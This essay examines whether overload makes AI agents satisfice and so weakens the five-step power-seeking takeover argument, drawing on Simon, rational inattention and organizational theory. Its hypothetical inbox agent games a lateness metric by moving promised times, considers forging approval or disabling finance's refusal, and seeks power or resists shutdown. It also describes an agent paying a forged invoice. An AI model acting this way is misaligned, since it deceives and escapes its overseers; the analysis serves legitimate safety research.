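# Does environmental overload weaken the optimization pressure assumed in AI threat models?

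## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Today it is usually a language model that can use tools, such as a mail account or a payment system. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe concern agents that pursue one objective steadily and hard, and gather money, access and influence because these help them achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) trace such arguments back at least to 2008 papers by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

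Working conditions are usually messier than that picture suggests. Messages interrupt the work, sensor readings are misleading, and there is more to read than time to read it. Overload means more demands, signals or interruptions than an agent can process in the time it has. Overloaded people often settle for an acceptable option and stop looking for a better one. The question is whether AI agents do the same and, if so, whether that weakens the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

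### An agent with a full inbox

A hypothetical company delivers chilled food to shops and hospitals. An AI agent runs its operations inbox. The agent reads the mail, books trucks, reorders stock and can spend up to €2,000 without asking. The company has told it to keep deliveries on time. One Monday morning, a truck breaks down with nine orders aboard. While the agent looks for a replacement, 140 messages arrive, an alarm goes off in the cold store, a hospital changes its order twice, and the finance manager writes that outside carriers now need approval.

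A maximizer picks the option that scores highest on its objective. In the standard theory the score is an expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* (revised 2024) writes as V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), the sum of each possible outcome's value u multiplied by its probability p. If an on-time delivery is worth 100 and a late one 20, a carrier with a 90% chance of arriving on time scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, and a carrier with a 70% chance scores 76. A maximizer in the full sense calculates this score for all 60 carriers in the company's directory and for everything else it could do that morning, including things nobody put on a list, like borrowing a truck from a competitor or changing the finance manager's mind.

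A satisficer takes the first option it finds that meets a "good enough" threshold, called its aspiration level. Suppose an agent wants a truck by eleven for under €900. It works down the directory, books the fourth carrier, and never learns that the thirty-first would have come at ten for €600. Herbert Simon proposed the idea in 1955. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of the research since then, point out two details that matter for an agent with a busy inbox. Simon thought it more realistic to give each attribute its own aspiration level, so that price and arrival time each have to pass and the agent never trades one off against the other. The levels also change. After eight refusals, for example, the agent may raise its price limit to €1,100 and keep looking.

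Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. Its link to maximizing is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from 1944. If an agent's preferences meet three conditions, then some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The conditions are these:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
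- Continuity (the "Archimedean" axiom): if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not reverse the preference between them.

An agent breaks the ordering condition if, at one moment, it prefers carrier A to B, B to C and C to A. If it prefers A at nine o'clock and B at ten, it may just have read a new message in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimenters who studied people often confused these two cases. It would be easy to make the same mistake with an interrupted AI agent.

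The similar-sounding term "error-incoherence" means the share of a model's error that varies from run to run instead of repeating. If we replayed the same Monday a hundred times and the agent wrongly booked the same unrefrigerated van in every run, its error-incoherence would be low. If it made a different mistake each time, its error-incoherence would be high. We couldn't tell from either result whether the agent's preferences are consistent.

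### Four kinds of overload

Noise in observations is error or random variation in what the agent sees. For example, the cold-store sensor might read nine degrees when the room is at four, leading the agent to send a technician to a compressor that works. The agent may have searched as hard as ever for the right response to nine degrees, so bad outcomes under noise are weak evidence that an agent has stopped trying.

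After an interruption, an agent has to recover its place in the task. This is especially hard for a language model, which can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. When the record of the morning's work outgrows the window, the software around the model may use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a short summary. If the summary leaves out the finance manager's message, the agent returns to the truck problem with the same goal but without one of its limits. Compaction could also remove the goal while preserving that limit.

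An environment can also overload an agent with too much information or too many options. Twenty stops on a delivery round can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and an agent that checked a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all. Routing software is far faster because it doesn't check every order, but the general difficulty remains. Artinger and colleagues count scheduling and itinerary problems among those that become "intractable", meaning that no mind or machine can identify the best option once there are enough of them. No agent can be a strict maximizer on such a problem, whether or not it is overloaded.

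Competing demands are different again, because more time would not remove them. Sales wants every order out, finance wants no outside carriers, and the food-safety rules forbid the only van that is free. An agent with an aspiration level for each demand may find no option that meets them all, and then has to lower at least one. Competing demands also make the evidence harder to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, rather than because it is working against its users. An observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell which of these explains it.

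### Selection pressure and search effort

Optimization pressure is whatever pushes behavior toward outcomes that score high on an objective. One part of it is selection pressure, which is how training or competition shapes what kind of agent exists. Before the food company had its agent, a developer ran the model through thousands of simulated inboxes and rewarded it when deliveries arrived on time. Each round strengthened whatever in the network had led to reward. The company then tried three vendors' agents for a month and kept one. The other part is search effort, which is how hard an existing agent looks for better options when it acts. On Monday, that includes how many carriers the agent checks, whether it thinks of splitting the load, and whether it looks again after booking.

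A bottle cap holds water in very well because engineers have refined it, but it does no searching itself. Abram Demski discusses this example in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a reply to a paper that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that run an internal search for high-scoring options. Demski thought that definition was too narrow. Some processes, including training, can try many candidates and keep the best. Others, like a heat-seeking missile, get only one path through the world, so every move counts. The inbox agent at work is in the same position as the missile, since it cannot undo sending a truck to the wrong hospital. It may search before each move, as a chess program does. But Demski allows that something could steer powerfully toward a target without any internal search, and a well-drilled habit would be one example, so low search effort does not guarantee a weak push.

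It is hard to tell from an agent's performance what selection pressure has produced in it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) treats a trained AI as a collection of patterns that gain or lose influence according to the behavior they cause. A "motivation" is a pattern that favors actions it expects to lead to some result, which can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. Three very different agents could earn top marks in the simulated inboxes. One pursues reward itself. Another has its own long-term aim and performs well because that keeps it in use. A third has a patchwork of local habits that happen to produce punctual deliveries. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment,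 depending on the motive behind it. In the original post, Mallen and Shlegeris also expect dangerous systems to fall short of the best possible score, because training will not have pushed their behavior "arbitrarily hard".

Overload could reduce an agent's search without changing the selection that took place in training. On a bad Monday, the agent checks four carriers, where on a quiet day it might have checked all sixty. But the overload doesn't alter the training that formed the agent, so it still has whatever motives it had on Sunday. If anything, an agent with no time to deliberate probably relies more on the habits that training gave it.

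The separation is incomplete. Developers can put overload into the simulated inboxes, and companies drop agents that cope badly with busy days. Overload then helps determine which agents are selected, favoring those that get the deliveries out anyway. Only experiments can show whether those agents cope by accepting the first decent truck or by getting better at finding the best one quickly.

### The takeover argument in five steps

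A threat model is a stated chain of steps by which AI could cause a given harm. In a small-scale example, a criminal might forge a supplier's invoice and email it to a company, whose AI agent pays it and loses the money. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the term for careful assessments of how AI might lead to catastrophe, and adds that anyone proposing a threat model may argue for its assumptions or simply stipulate them. Bales stipulates that no "unbounded and insatiable" agents will appear, and still describes a route to catastrophe through disinformation, cyberattacks, concentrated wealth and other harms that make one another worse. So not every threat model includes a tireless optimizer. Loss of control is also a broad category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to cover intentional acts as well as accidents,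 many systems as well as one, and a gradual shift of economic and cultural influence toward AI.

The takeover argument is the one that relies on optimization, and it has been divided up in different ways. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) uses three steps, Bales and colleagues ask four questions, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) has six premises. Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The argument also fits into five steps, which leave out Carlsmith's premises about commercial incentives and about whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. One step covers both seeking power and disempowering humanity, while the agent's steady pursuit of its goal and people's failure to stop it are separate steps. In these steps, "strong optimization" means a lot of search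 effort applied consistently to one objective.

1. Capable agent. People build and deploy an agent that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans from a model of the world, and the model is good enough to show what power would do for it. *Assumes planning ability, but not strong optimization.*
2. Wrong goal. The agent's objective differs from what its makers intended. In training, the inbox agent earned reward whenever no order carried the mark "late", so it came to pursue the absence of the mark, and quietly moves the promised delivery times. *Does not assume strong optimization.*
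3. Steady pursuit. The agent keeps working toward that objective in new situations and around obstacles, including the obstacles people put there. *Assumes strong optimization.*
4. Power as a means. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any objective, so the agent goes after them, far enough to take control away from people. *Assumes strong optimization.*
5. Failure to stop it. People notice too late, or cannot correct the agent because it resists. *Assumes strong optimization where the failure depends on active resistance; people can also fail through haste or dependence on the system.*

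Step 4 relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often given that name: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last is enough for a takeover. Thorstad compares pursuing power to robbing a bank, which would help most people get many things they want, though few people do it. The inbox agent would likewise find a larger spending limit useful. It might ask for one, forge the finance manager's approval, or try to make the finance department unable to refuse. An agent would have to be a much more relentless optimizer to try the last of these than to ask.

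Researchers disagree about how relentless the agent has to be. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that it maximizes expected utility, that it plans in all circumstances, or that its objectives are long-term, so showing that real agents are imperfect maximizers does not by itself refute this version of the argument. Carlsmith also lists muddled concepts of agency among the most likely ways for the argument to mislead. Grace argues that the forces that make AI systems goal-directed have some finite strength, that disaster requires some amount of goal-directedness, and that nobody has measured either.

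### The thesis and its rival

The thesis that overload weakens the threat combines claims that different people hold. Simon argues that agents with limited attention and computing power satisfice, meaning they stop at an option that is good enough. Grace extends this to AI risk. Exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pushes toward a goal is at best a "pseudo-agent", which tends to bring the goal about in a range of circumstances but will not take every effective opportunity to do so. Many useful systems could be much less agent-like than humans. Bales adds that current techniques may naturally produce constrained agents, or customers may prefer them, because unbounded ones act unpredictably. In its strongest form, the combined thesis is that the real world always holds more than an agent can process, that agents in such a world satisfice,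 drop things and pick them up again, and that steady pursuit and the drive for power (steps 3 and 4) therefore describe an agent found only in thought experiments. On this view, the inbox agent books the fourth carrier on Monday morning, moves on to the cold store, and never tries to get a bigger budget.

The main rival view comes from Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioral sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long tasks in the real world are full of obstacles, so an AI that succeeds at them wants things in this sense almost by definition. To imagine the success without the wanting is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". On this view, overload is one more obstacle. An agent that is knocked off course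 by it cannot yet do the job, and developers will keep improving such agents until they can. By the time an agent can be left alone with the inbox through a month of such Mondays, it will return to its objective after every interruption and find a way around anything that stands between it and an on-time delivery, including the finance manager.

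## How limited attention changes rational choice

Both views accept that the inbox agent cannot examine everything it might do on Monday morning. They disagree about how the agent responds to that limit, as economists and psychologists have since the 1950s. One tradition holds that a limited agent gives up maximizing, while the other holds that it still maximizes but takes into account the attention that searching uses. If the second is right, a busy agent that searches very little will search hard again as soon as it has attention to spare.

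### Stopping at good enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist's ideal agent as one that has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do such calculations, or could. He proposed a much coarser score, in which an outcome gets 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. The agent looks for any action that leads to a 1. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 as satisfactory and take the first offer that reaches it.

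This can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, the rules allow about 10²⁴ sequences. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, Simon cut the number to examine to fewer than 100. The method depends on recognizing a won position. An inbox agent that misjudges which carriers are reliable would stop just as early but choose the wrong carrier.

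When no option is good enough, Simon's agent can lower its aspiration level, as the inbox agent did when it raised its price limit, or it can consider options it had left out. Simon thought that more persistent organisms do more of the latter. He once gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the listed options and tried to invent safer ones.

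The thesis that overload weakens the threat depends on agents lowering their standards. A rushed agent probably widens its search less, because doing so takes time. But some standards can't be lowered, such as when a hospital must have its order by eleven. If every carrier has refused, the agent may start considering whether to forge the finance manager's approval. It would still be a satisficer, because it would take the first option that got the order there on time.

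### An organism without a utility function

In a second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how little an organism needs to know and calculate to stay alive. The organism wanders through a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the branch points. It can see a short way ahead and store a limited amount of energy. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes the organism as exploring when its energy is below the level it needs and resting once its energy is above that level.

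Four quantities determine whether it starves:

- p is the chance that a given branch point holds food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings about dᵛ new branch points into view, and the chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The organism needs v moves to reach food once it has seen it, so it has H − v moves in which to spot some. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

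(1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ)

and its chance of surviving is 1 minus that. Simon set p at 1 in 10,000, d at 10, v at 3 and H − v at 100. The organism then sees 1,000 new points with each move and 100,000 in all, and it starves about once in 22,000 searches. (Simon rounded more coarsely along the way and got 1 in 10,000.) On average, it sees food after ten or eleven moves, so it can spend most of its time resting.

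This procedure doesn't require a utility function. Any heap of food will do, so the organism doesn't need to judge whether one is better than another. Simon extended the model to an organism with several needs, such as food and water. If it can store enough of each, it can attend to whichever need becomes urgent first, without a common scale for comparing the value of food and water.

The organism can be this simple because food is easy to find in its maze. With the other numbers unchanged, it would starve in 37% of its searches if either food were ten times scarcer or it could see two moves ahead instead of three. Natural selection would then strongly favor organisms that saw farther or stored more. A market that drops slow delivery agents could have a similar effect. Settling for a good-enough option is therefore safe only where such options are easy to find.

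Surroundings can also make it easy to maximize. *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures* (2018) formalizes Simon's point in a model where an agent may know, for example, that its options are sorted by capacity. If the carrier directory lists sixty trucks from cheapest to most expensive, the inbox agent can find the cheapest by reading the first line. An AI agent with sorting, filtering and route-planning software may therefore maximize on a long list that would force a person to satisfice.

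### A price on attention

The rival tradition keeps the utility function and adds a cost. Christopher Sims, in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), modeled a person as a communication channel that can carry only so much information in a given time. Such a person has to choose what to pay attention to, and chooses well. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what this agent does when it picks from a set of options. It maximizes

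expected utility − λ × information processed

where λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of information. Overload raises this price. If the inbox agent can take in only so much before eleven o'clock, then whatever attention it gives to carriers is lost to the cold store, and each new alarm makes that loss larger.

The model measures information by how far the agent's choices move from its defaults. Let q(a) be the probability that the agent would take action a before looking into the case at hand, and p(a) the probability after looking. If p equals q, the agent has learned nothing that affects its choice and incurs no penalty. The penalty grows as p moves further from q.

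The best p follows from a short argument. Suppose the agent shifts a sliver of probability from action b to action a. For each unit of probability shifted, it gains u(a) − u(b) in utility. It also pays an extra λ × [ln(p(a)/q(a)) − ln(p(b)/q(b))] for information. At the best p these two amounts are equal, since otherwise some further shift would leave the agent better off. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

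p(a) / p(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp((u(a) − u(b)) / λ)

The probability of each action is proportional to its default probability times exp(utility/λ). When information is easy to acquire, λ is small, so the exponential term dominates and the agent almost always takes the best action. When information is very hard to acquire, λ is large, so that term is close to 1 for every action and the agent follows its default probabilities.

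An agent chooses between two actions, one of which pays 1 and the other 0. Beforehand, each is equally likely to be the better one, so the default is 50:50. The chance of picking the better action is then exp(1/λ) / (exp(1/λ) + 1). The third column below gives the distance from the default in bits, which is one way to measure search effort. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The last column uses a different default, where the agent starts with only a 5% chance of taking the better action.

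| Price of information (λ) | Chance of the better action, 50:50 default | Shift from the 50:50 default | Chance of the better action, 5% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.87 bits | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.01 bits | 0.06 |

With the 50:50 default, an agent facing the highest price picks the better action barely more often than chance. Its utilities are the same in every row, and if the price fell back to 0.25 it would again pick the better action 98% of the time. An observer who watched it only briefly at the highest price might wrongly conclude that it had no objective.

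Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering λ, because only the ratio of utility to λ matters. At a λ of 4, an agent choosing between outcomes worth 16 and 0 still chooses the better one 98% of the time. So this model predicts that overload will make an agent careless about small things long before large ones. An agent that placed a very high value on avoiding shutdown would notice a threat to its operation even under severe overload, provided it knew where such threats tend to appear.

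### Where a loaded agent ends up

The last column of the table can describe a good outcome or a bad one. Suppose the inbox agent could serve its delivery objective a little better by spending past its limit, but training has left it with a 95% default of asking first. Overload then makes the agent safer, reducing how often it overspends from 74% of the time on a quiet day (λ = 0.25) to 6% on a very busy one (λ = 4).

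Suppose a criminal sends the company a forged invoice. The agent should check the bank details, but nearly all the invoices in training were genuine, and its default is to pay without checking 95% of the time. With the same numbers as before, it checks 74% of the time on a quiet day and 6% on a busy one, so overload makes the company much easier to defraud.

An overloaded agent falls back on its defaults, and whether this makes it safe depends on the defaults. Some safety researchers would deliberately rely on defaults, for instance with "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best few percent of what a trusted default would do. But an agent whose good behavior takes effort, such as rereading the finance manager's rules before each payment, would become more dangerous when overloaded.

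Both examples treat the default as a fixed habit, which is a reasonable simplification for a trained model. Matějka and McKay's agent also chooses its defaults to suit the situations it expects, and if information is hard enough to acquire, it may stop considering some options altogether. For example, it could stop considering "ask the finance manager" because asking had rarely helped.

### Is satisficing just maximizing with the costs counted?

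Simon's house seller example shows how easily economists could absorb satisficing into their own theory. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the lowest price the seller should accept each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and continuing optimally. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has three days. On the last day the seller must take whatever is offered, which averages $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore accept $15,000 or more. Half of all offers reach that, and they average $17,500, so a seller who still has the house at the start of the second day can expect ($17,500 + $15,000)/2 = $16,250, which is the lowest price to accept on the first day.

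A seller who follows this plan takes the first offer above a threshold, and lowers the threshold over time. This looks like satisficing, although no other plan has a higher expected price. But Simon pointed out that to work out the plan, the seller has to know the probability of every possible offer on every later day. A real seller starts high, sees what offers come in and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities.

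To search for exactly as long as it is worth searching, an agent needs to know what further search would require and what it would find. Simon's central argument, the root of what later writers called the regress objection, was that the agent generally doesn't know this. Trying to find out also takes attention, so the agent would first have to decide how much attention to spend on that, which raises the same problem again. At some point it has to stop without having proved that it is the right time to stop. *Embodied Heuristics* argues that economists who turned Simon's idea into "optimization under constraints" misread it, because Simon wanted to study choices in which the conditions for optimizing don't hold. *Mind, rationality, and cognition* likewise describes rules of thumb as the way people satisfice when they cannot optimize.

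In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate. They asked which program is best for an agent to run, instead of which action is best for it to take. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average over a stated class of environments, as any other program its hardware could run. One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that has to classify each letter before a deadline. The machine only has to run its program, because the designer has already settled how much thinking each letter gets.

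A designer still has to find that program, and Russell and Subramanian knew that this is usually infeasible. They therefore also defined a looser standard, which a program meets if, on sufficiently hard problems, it would match the best program when given a computer faster by some constant factor.

The same trade-off applies to the evolution of animals. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) simulates an animal whose intelligence is defined as the distance at which it can detect food. The animal burns more energy as that distance grows. When the distance is very short, a small increase shortens the animal's life, because the extra food it finds doesn't replace the extra energy it burns.

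Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). For a given task, they identify the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit, net of the time and mental effort it uses, and then check whether people behave that way. Evolution and experience can shape this strategy gradually, so they don't assume that people calculate it on the spot. In one set of experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues had people start from a rough guess at a number and adjust it for as long as they liked. As the theory predicts, people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high.

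These replies answer part of the objection. An agent does not have to solve the regress while it is acting if training has already given it sensible habits about when to stop searching. For an AI model, training takes the place of the designer by trying out many versions of the program and strengthening what works. But the result is fitted to the training environments, and Simon's problem returns when the agent meets a situation unlike any of them. Nobody has worked out how long it should search there, so it may stop far too early or far too late.

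We often can't tell from behavior which description is right. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* models satisficing animals by giving them a utility function in which extra food is worth little when food is plentiful. So someone might still be able to fit a utility function to Simon's organism, even though it doesn't need one. Ariel Rubinstein's textbook *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* shows that a satisficer that always goes through its options in the same order, with the same threshold, makes choices that fit a single consistent ranking. An inbox agent that always reads the directory from the top will therefore look coherent, but if overload changes the order in which it notices carriers, it will look inconsistent even though its standards haven't changed.

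A better test is to make searching easier and see whether the agent searches more. An agent that takes the effort of searching into account will do so immediately. A satisficer with a fixed threshold won't, because the fourth carrier is still acceptable. Simon's satisficer falls between the two, since its aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find.

Simon turned the 1956 maze into a story, which a blog reprinted as *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020). A man named Hugo lives in a castle of endless rooms, a few of which contain a table with a meal. He spends about three hours a day looking for food and ten hours wandering and daydreaming. One day he finds a table with dark rye bread, decides he would prefer white, and walks on. He later develops a taste for ripe olives, and his searches grow longer. Hugo is still not a maximizer, but his standards rise because he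 has time to spare. The standards of an AI agent that settles for the fourth carrier on Monday could also rise in a quiet week.

### Habit and search

Simon later called behavior "substantively rational" if it suits the agent's goals within the limits set by its circumstances. We can predict what such an agent will do from its goals and surroundings, without asking how it decides. The fourth step of the takeover argument is a prediction of this kind, that an agent with almost any goal will need money, access and survival. The prediction is much weaker for agents that seldom derive their actions from their goals.

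There is good reason to think that most agents seldom compare all their options, because a long task, like a delivery round with many stops, allows far more sequences of actions than any agent can check. Even an agent that cared only about its training objective might therefore have to rely mostly on habits that had served that objective well in the past. Organizations deal with complexity in much the same way, and *Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction* describes routines as their main means of doing so.

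An agent that can't search all the time may still plan when a decision is important, as people do, and one of its learned habits may be to stop and plan. Limits on search therefore don't imply the stronger claim, made by some alignment researchers, that training never installs the objective itself, only habits that used to score well.

Habits can also make search far more powerful by directing it toward promising options. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search procedure that looks ahead along them. Without the search, the network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. An earlier version that had beaten the European champion scored 3,144. With the search, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, which means the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

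So an agent that can no longer search through its options may remain very skilled, but mainly at things it has practiced. These include routine tasks, such as paying an invoice or rebooking a truck, and any harmful shortcuts that training happened to reward. The agent would have no practiced habit to rely on when devising an original plan to take control of the company, let alone anything larger. If overload suppresses any behavior that the takeover argument depends on, it should be this kind of planning, unless the agent can postpone it until it has less to do.

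## How firms and interrupted people behave under overload

Companies are probably the best-documented goal-seekers that work under constant overload. An agent that can postpone its planning until a quiet week loses little by being busy today, but companies rarely get such a week. Their managers face more messages, problems and conflicting demands than anyone could handle, yet many companies keep pursuing profit for decades.

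Firms can cope with overload by dividing up the work. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes a long line of research that interprets organizations as responses to the limits of human attention. A hierarchy and a division of tasks direct each person to a small part of the whole. Researchers disagree about whether organizations are more rational than their members. According to Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Herbert Simon asked why they are more rational, while James March asked why they are less so. Gibbons thinks an organization can be both, but finds March's question more useful for understanding real ones.

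### One goal at a time

March's answer starts from conflict. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". In the chilled-food company, sales and finance are at odds over outside carriers, and they never agree on how many euros a late order is worth. They only need arrangements that keep the company running while they disagree. *Content and process* (2023), a review of this tradition, describes three:

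- Each department looks after its own goal and leaves the others to someone else.
- Managers attend to goals in sequence. This month they deal with late deliveries, and next month with what the extra trucks cost.
- The company keeps some slack, meaning resources beyond what it strictly needs. With a spare truck, it can satisfy sales and finance at once.

Cyert and March also thought that a firm's managers look for something better only when results fall below an aspiration level, and stop once results recover. They start close to the symptom and to what the firm already does. If deliveries run late, they check the drivers' schedules before they consider moving the warehouse. *An experimental study of micro-level heterogeneity in problemistic search* proposes a version in which people inside a firm are always searching both near and far from what it already does, and bad results shift more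 of that search farther away.

Cyert and March tested their approach on a department of a large store. Its staff set regular prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. They did not have to estimate how many more customers would buy it at $8.95. A computer program that followed the rule predicted the exact price of 188 of 197 items.

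So far, this resembles the agent in the thesis. But it matters which goals a firm drops. With two goals, it is obvious which one comes next when the first is satisfied. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, a study of the car industry, points out that with three or more the theory doesn't settle the order. *Content and process* describes several studies that help:

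- Obloj and Sengul found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any given one. Revenue and profit margin were exceptions.
- Gaba and Greve studied airlines' decisions about changing their fleets. Airlines responded more strongly to a poor safety record when profits were also low. Failing on both goals raised the question of survival, and managers gave priority to the goal they thought survival depended on.
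- Rowley and colleagues looked at firms that outside raters had marked down for poor governance. The firms least likely to adopt the practices that the raters favored were those that were also short of profit.

Other differences between the firms could explain some of these patterns. But the patterns suggest that severe pressure makes a firm concentrate on what it most needs and neglect the standards that outsiders set for it. An AI agent that reacted the same way would become more single-minded as its overload got worse.

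### The garbage can

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) gives a more extreme picture than March's earlier work. It describes organizations with unclear goals, methods that their own members don't understand, and participants who come and go. Universities are its main example. There, a decision such as whom to hire is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and favorite solutions they have at the time.

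They turned this into a computer simulation with twenty periods, ten decisions, twenty problems and ten people. One decision and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. The people have a limited supply of "energy", which stands for time and attention. Together they have 5.5 units per period, of which 60% has any effect, so their real capacity is 3.3. Three rules govern what happens:

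1. Each problem attaches itself to whichever open decision is closest to completion, out of those it has access to.
2. Each person works on whichever open decision is closest to completion, out of those he or she may take part in.
3. The organization makes a decision once the energy spent on it covers the needs of all the problems attached to it.

A decision can come about in three ways, which Cohen and colleagues call resolution, oversight and flight. Suppose the food company has to renew its contract with a carrier whose trucks keep breaking down. In resolution, managers work on the contract until it deals with the breakdowns. In oversight, they sign it before anyone connects it with the breakdowns. In flight, they argue about the breakdowns for weeks, until the people who care about them take the issue to a budget meeting instead, and the contract then goes through without fixing the breakdowns.

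Cohen and colleagues varied the load by changing how much energy each problem needs: 1.1 units under light load, 2.2 under moderate load and 3.3 under heavy load. Even under heavy load, the organization has just enough energy to solve everything by the end, since the twenty problems need 66 units and the twenty periods supply 66. But two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods, and people have only 3.3 units per period to solve them.

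| Load | Energy needed by each period's new problems | Capacity per period | Decisions made by oversight or flight | Total periods that decisions stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.2 | 3.3 | 45% | 19.5 |
| Moderate | 4.4 | 3.3 | 70% | 32.9 |
| Heavy | 6.6 | 3.3 | 64% | 46.1 |

The way the organization decides changes most between light and moderate load, when problems start to arrive faster than people can solve them. Beyond that point, extra load slows decisions but doesn't make oversight and flight more common. Over all 324 runs, the organization on average made nine in ten decisions but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved.

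The way the organization divided its work mattered even more than the load. Only 26% of decisions solved a problem when any problem could attach to any decision, compared with 58% when each problem had access to only one decision, although problems then took longer to attach to a decision. Reducing the load from heavy to light raised the share only from 36% to 55%.

Another result conflicts with the theory of limited attention, which predicts that an overloaded agent will neglect small matters long before large ones. In the garbage can model, important decisions were more likely than unimportant ones to solve nothing. Among decisions that arrived early in the hierarchical versions, the organization made 86% of the important ones by oversight or flight, which solve no problems, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

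The conflict comes from the rules of the simulation. The simulated people have no view about what matters and join whatever is nearest to completion. Cohen and colleagues assumed that the organization has no consistent goals, so their results show how load affects such an organization but don't show whether load would make an organization lose consistent goals. Critics have complained that the garbage can is more of a metaphor than a model. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, rebuilt it with problems and people that arrive at random and wait in queues. In their version, requiring managers to approve decisions made the resolution of problems more variable. The food company's new rule about outside carriers adds this kind of queue for the finance manager's approval.

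### What reaches the decision-maker

A real company doesn't leave attention to chance. It has weekly reports, budget meetings and job descriptions, and these determine much of what people notice. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, made this the basis of a theory of how firms behave. Attention, for Ocasio, includes noticing something, interpreting it, and spending time and effort on it. People attend both to issues, such as a late truck, and to answers, such as a list of approved carriers. The theory has three principles:

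1. **Focus of attention.** What decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on. An operations manager who is thinking about the cold store won't act on the late truck, however much the manager cares about it. Well-practiced actions are a partial exception, since an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.
2. **Situated attention.** What they focus on depends on the situation they are in. The same manager will notice costs in a budget meeting and delays in the loading bay.
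3. **Structural distribution of attention.** The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which situations they get into. Whoever decides that the manager attends the budget meeting also decides, indirectly, how much the manager thinks about costs.

Ocasio's evidence for the second principle includes field experiments on littering by Robert Cialdini and colleagues. In a clean place, people littered less after they saw someone else drop litter than when nobody did. Copying would have made them litter more. Cialdini's team concluded that seeing someone break the rule reminded people of it. People had presumably disapproved of littering all along, but the rule affected their behavior most when something drew their attention to it. The finance manager's limit could work the same way on an agent that has read it and moved on.

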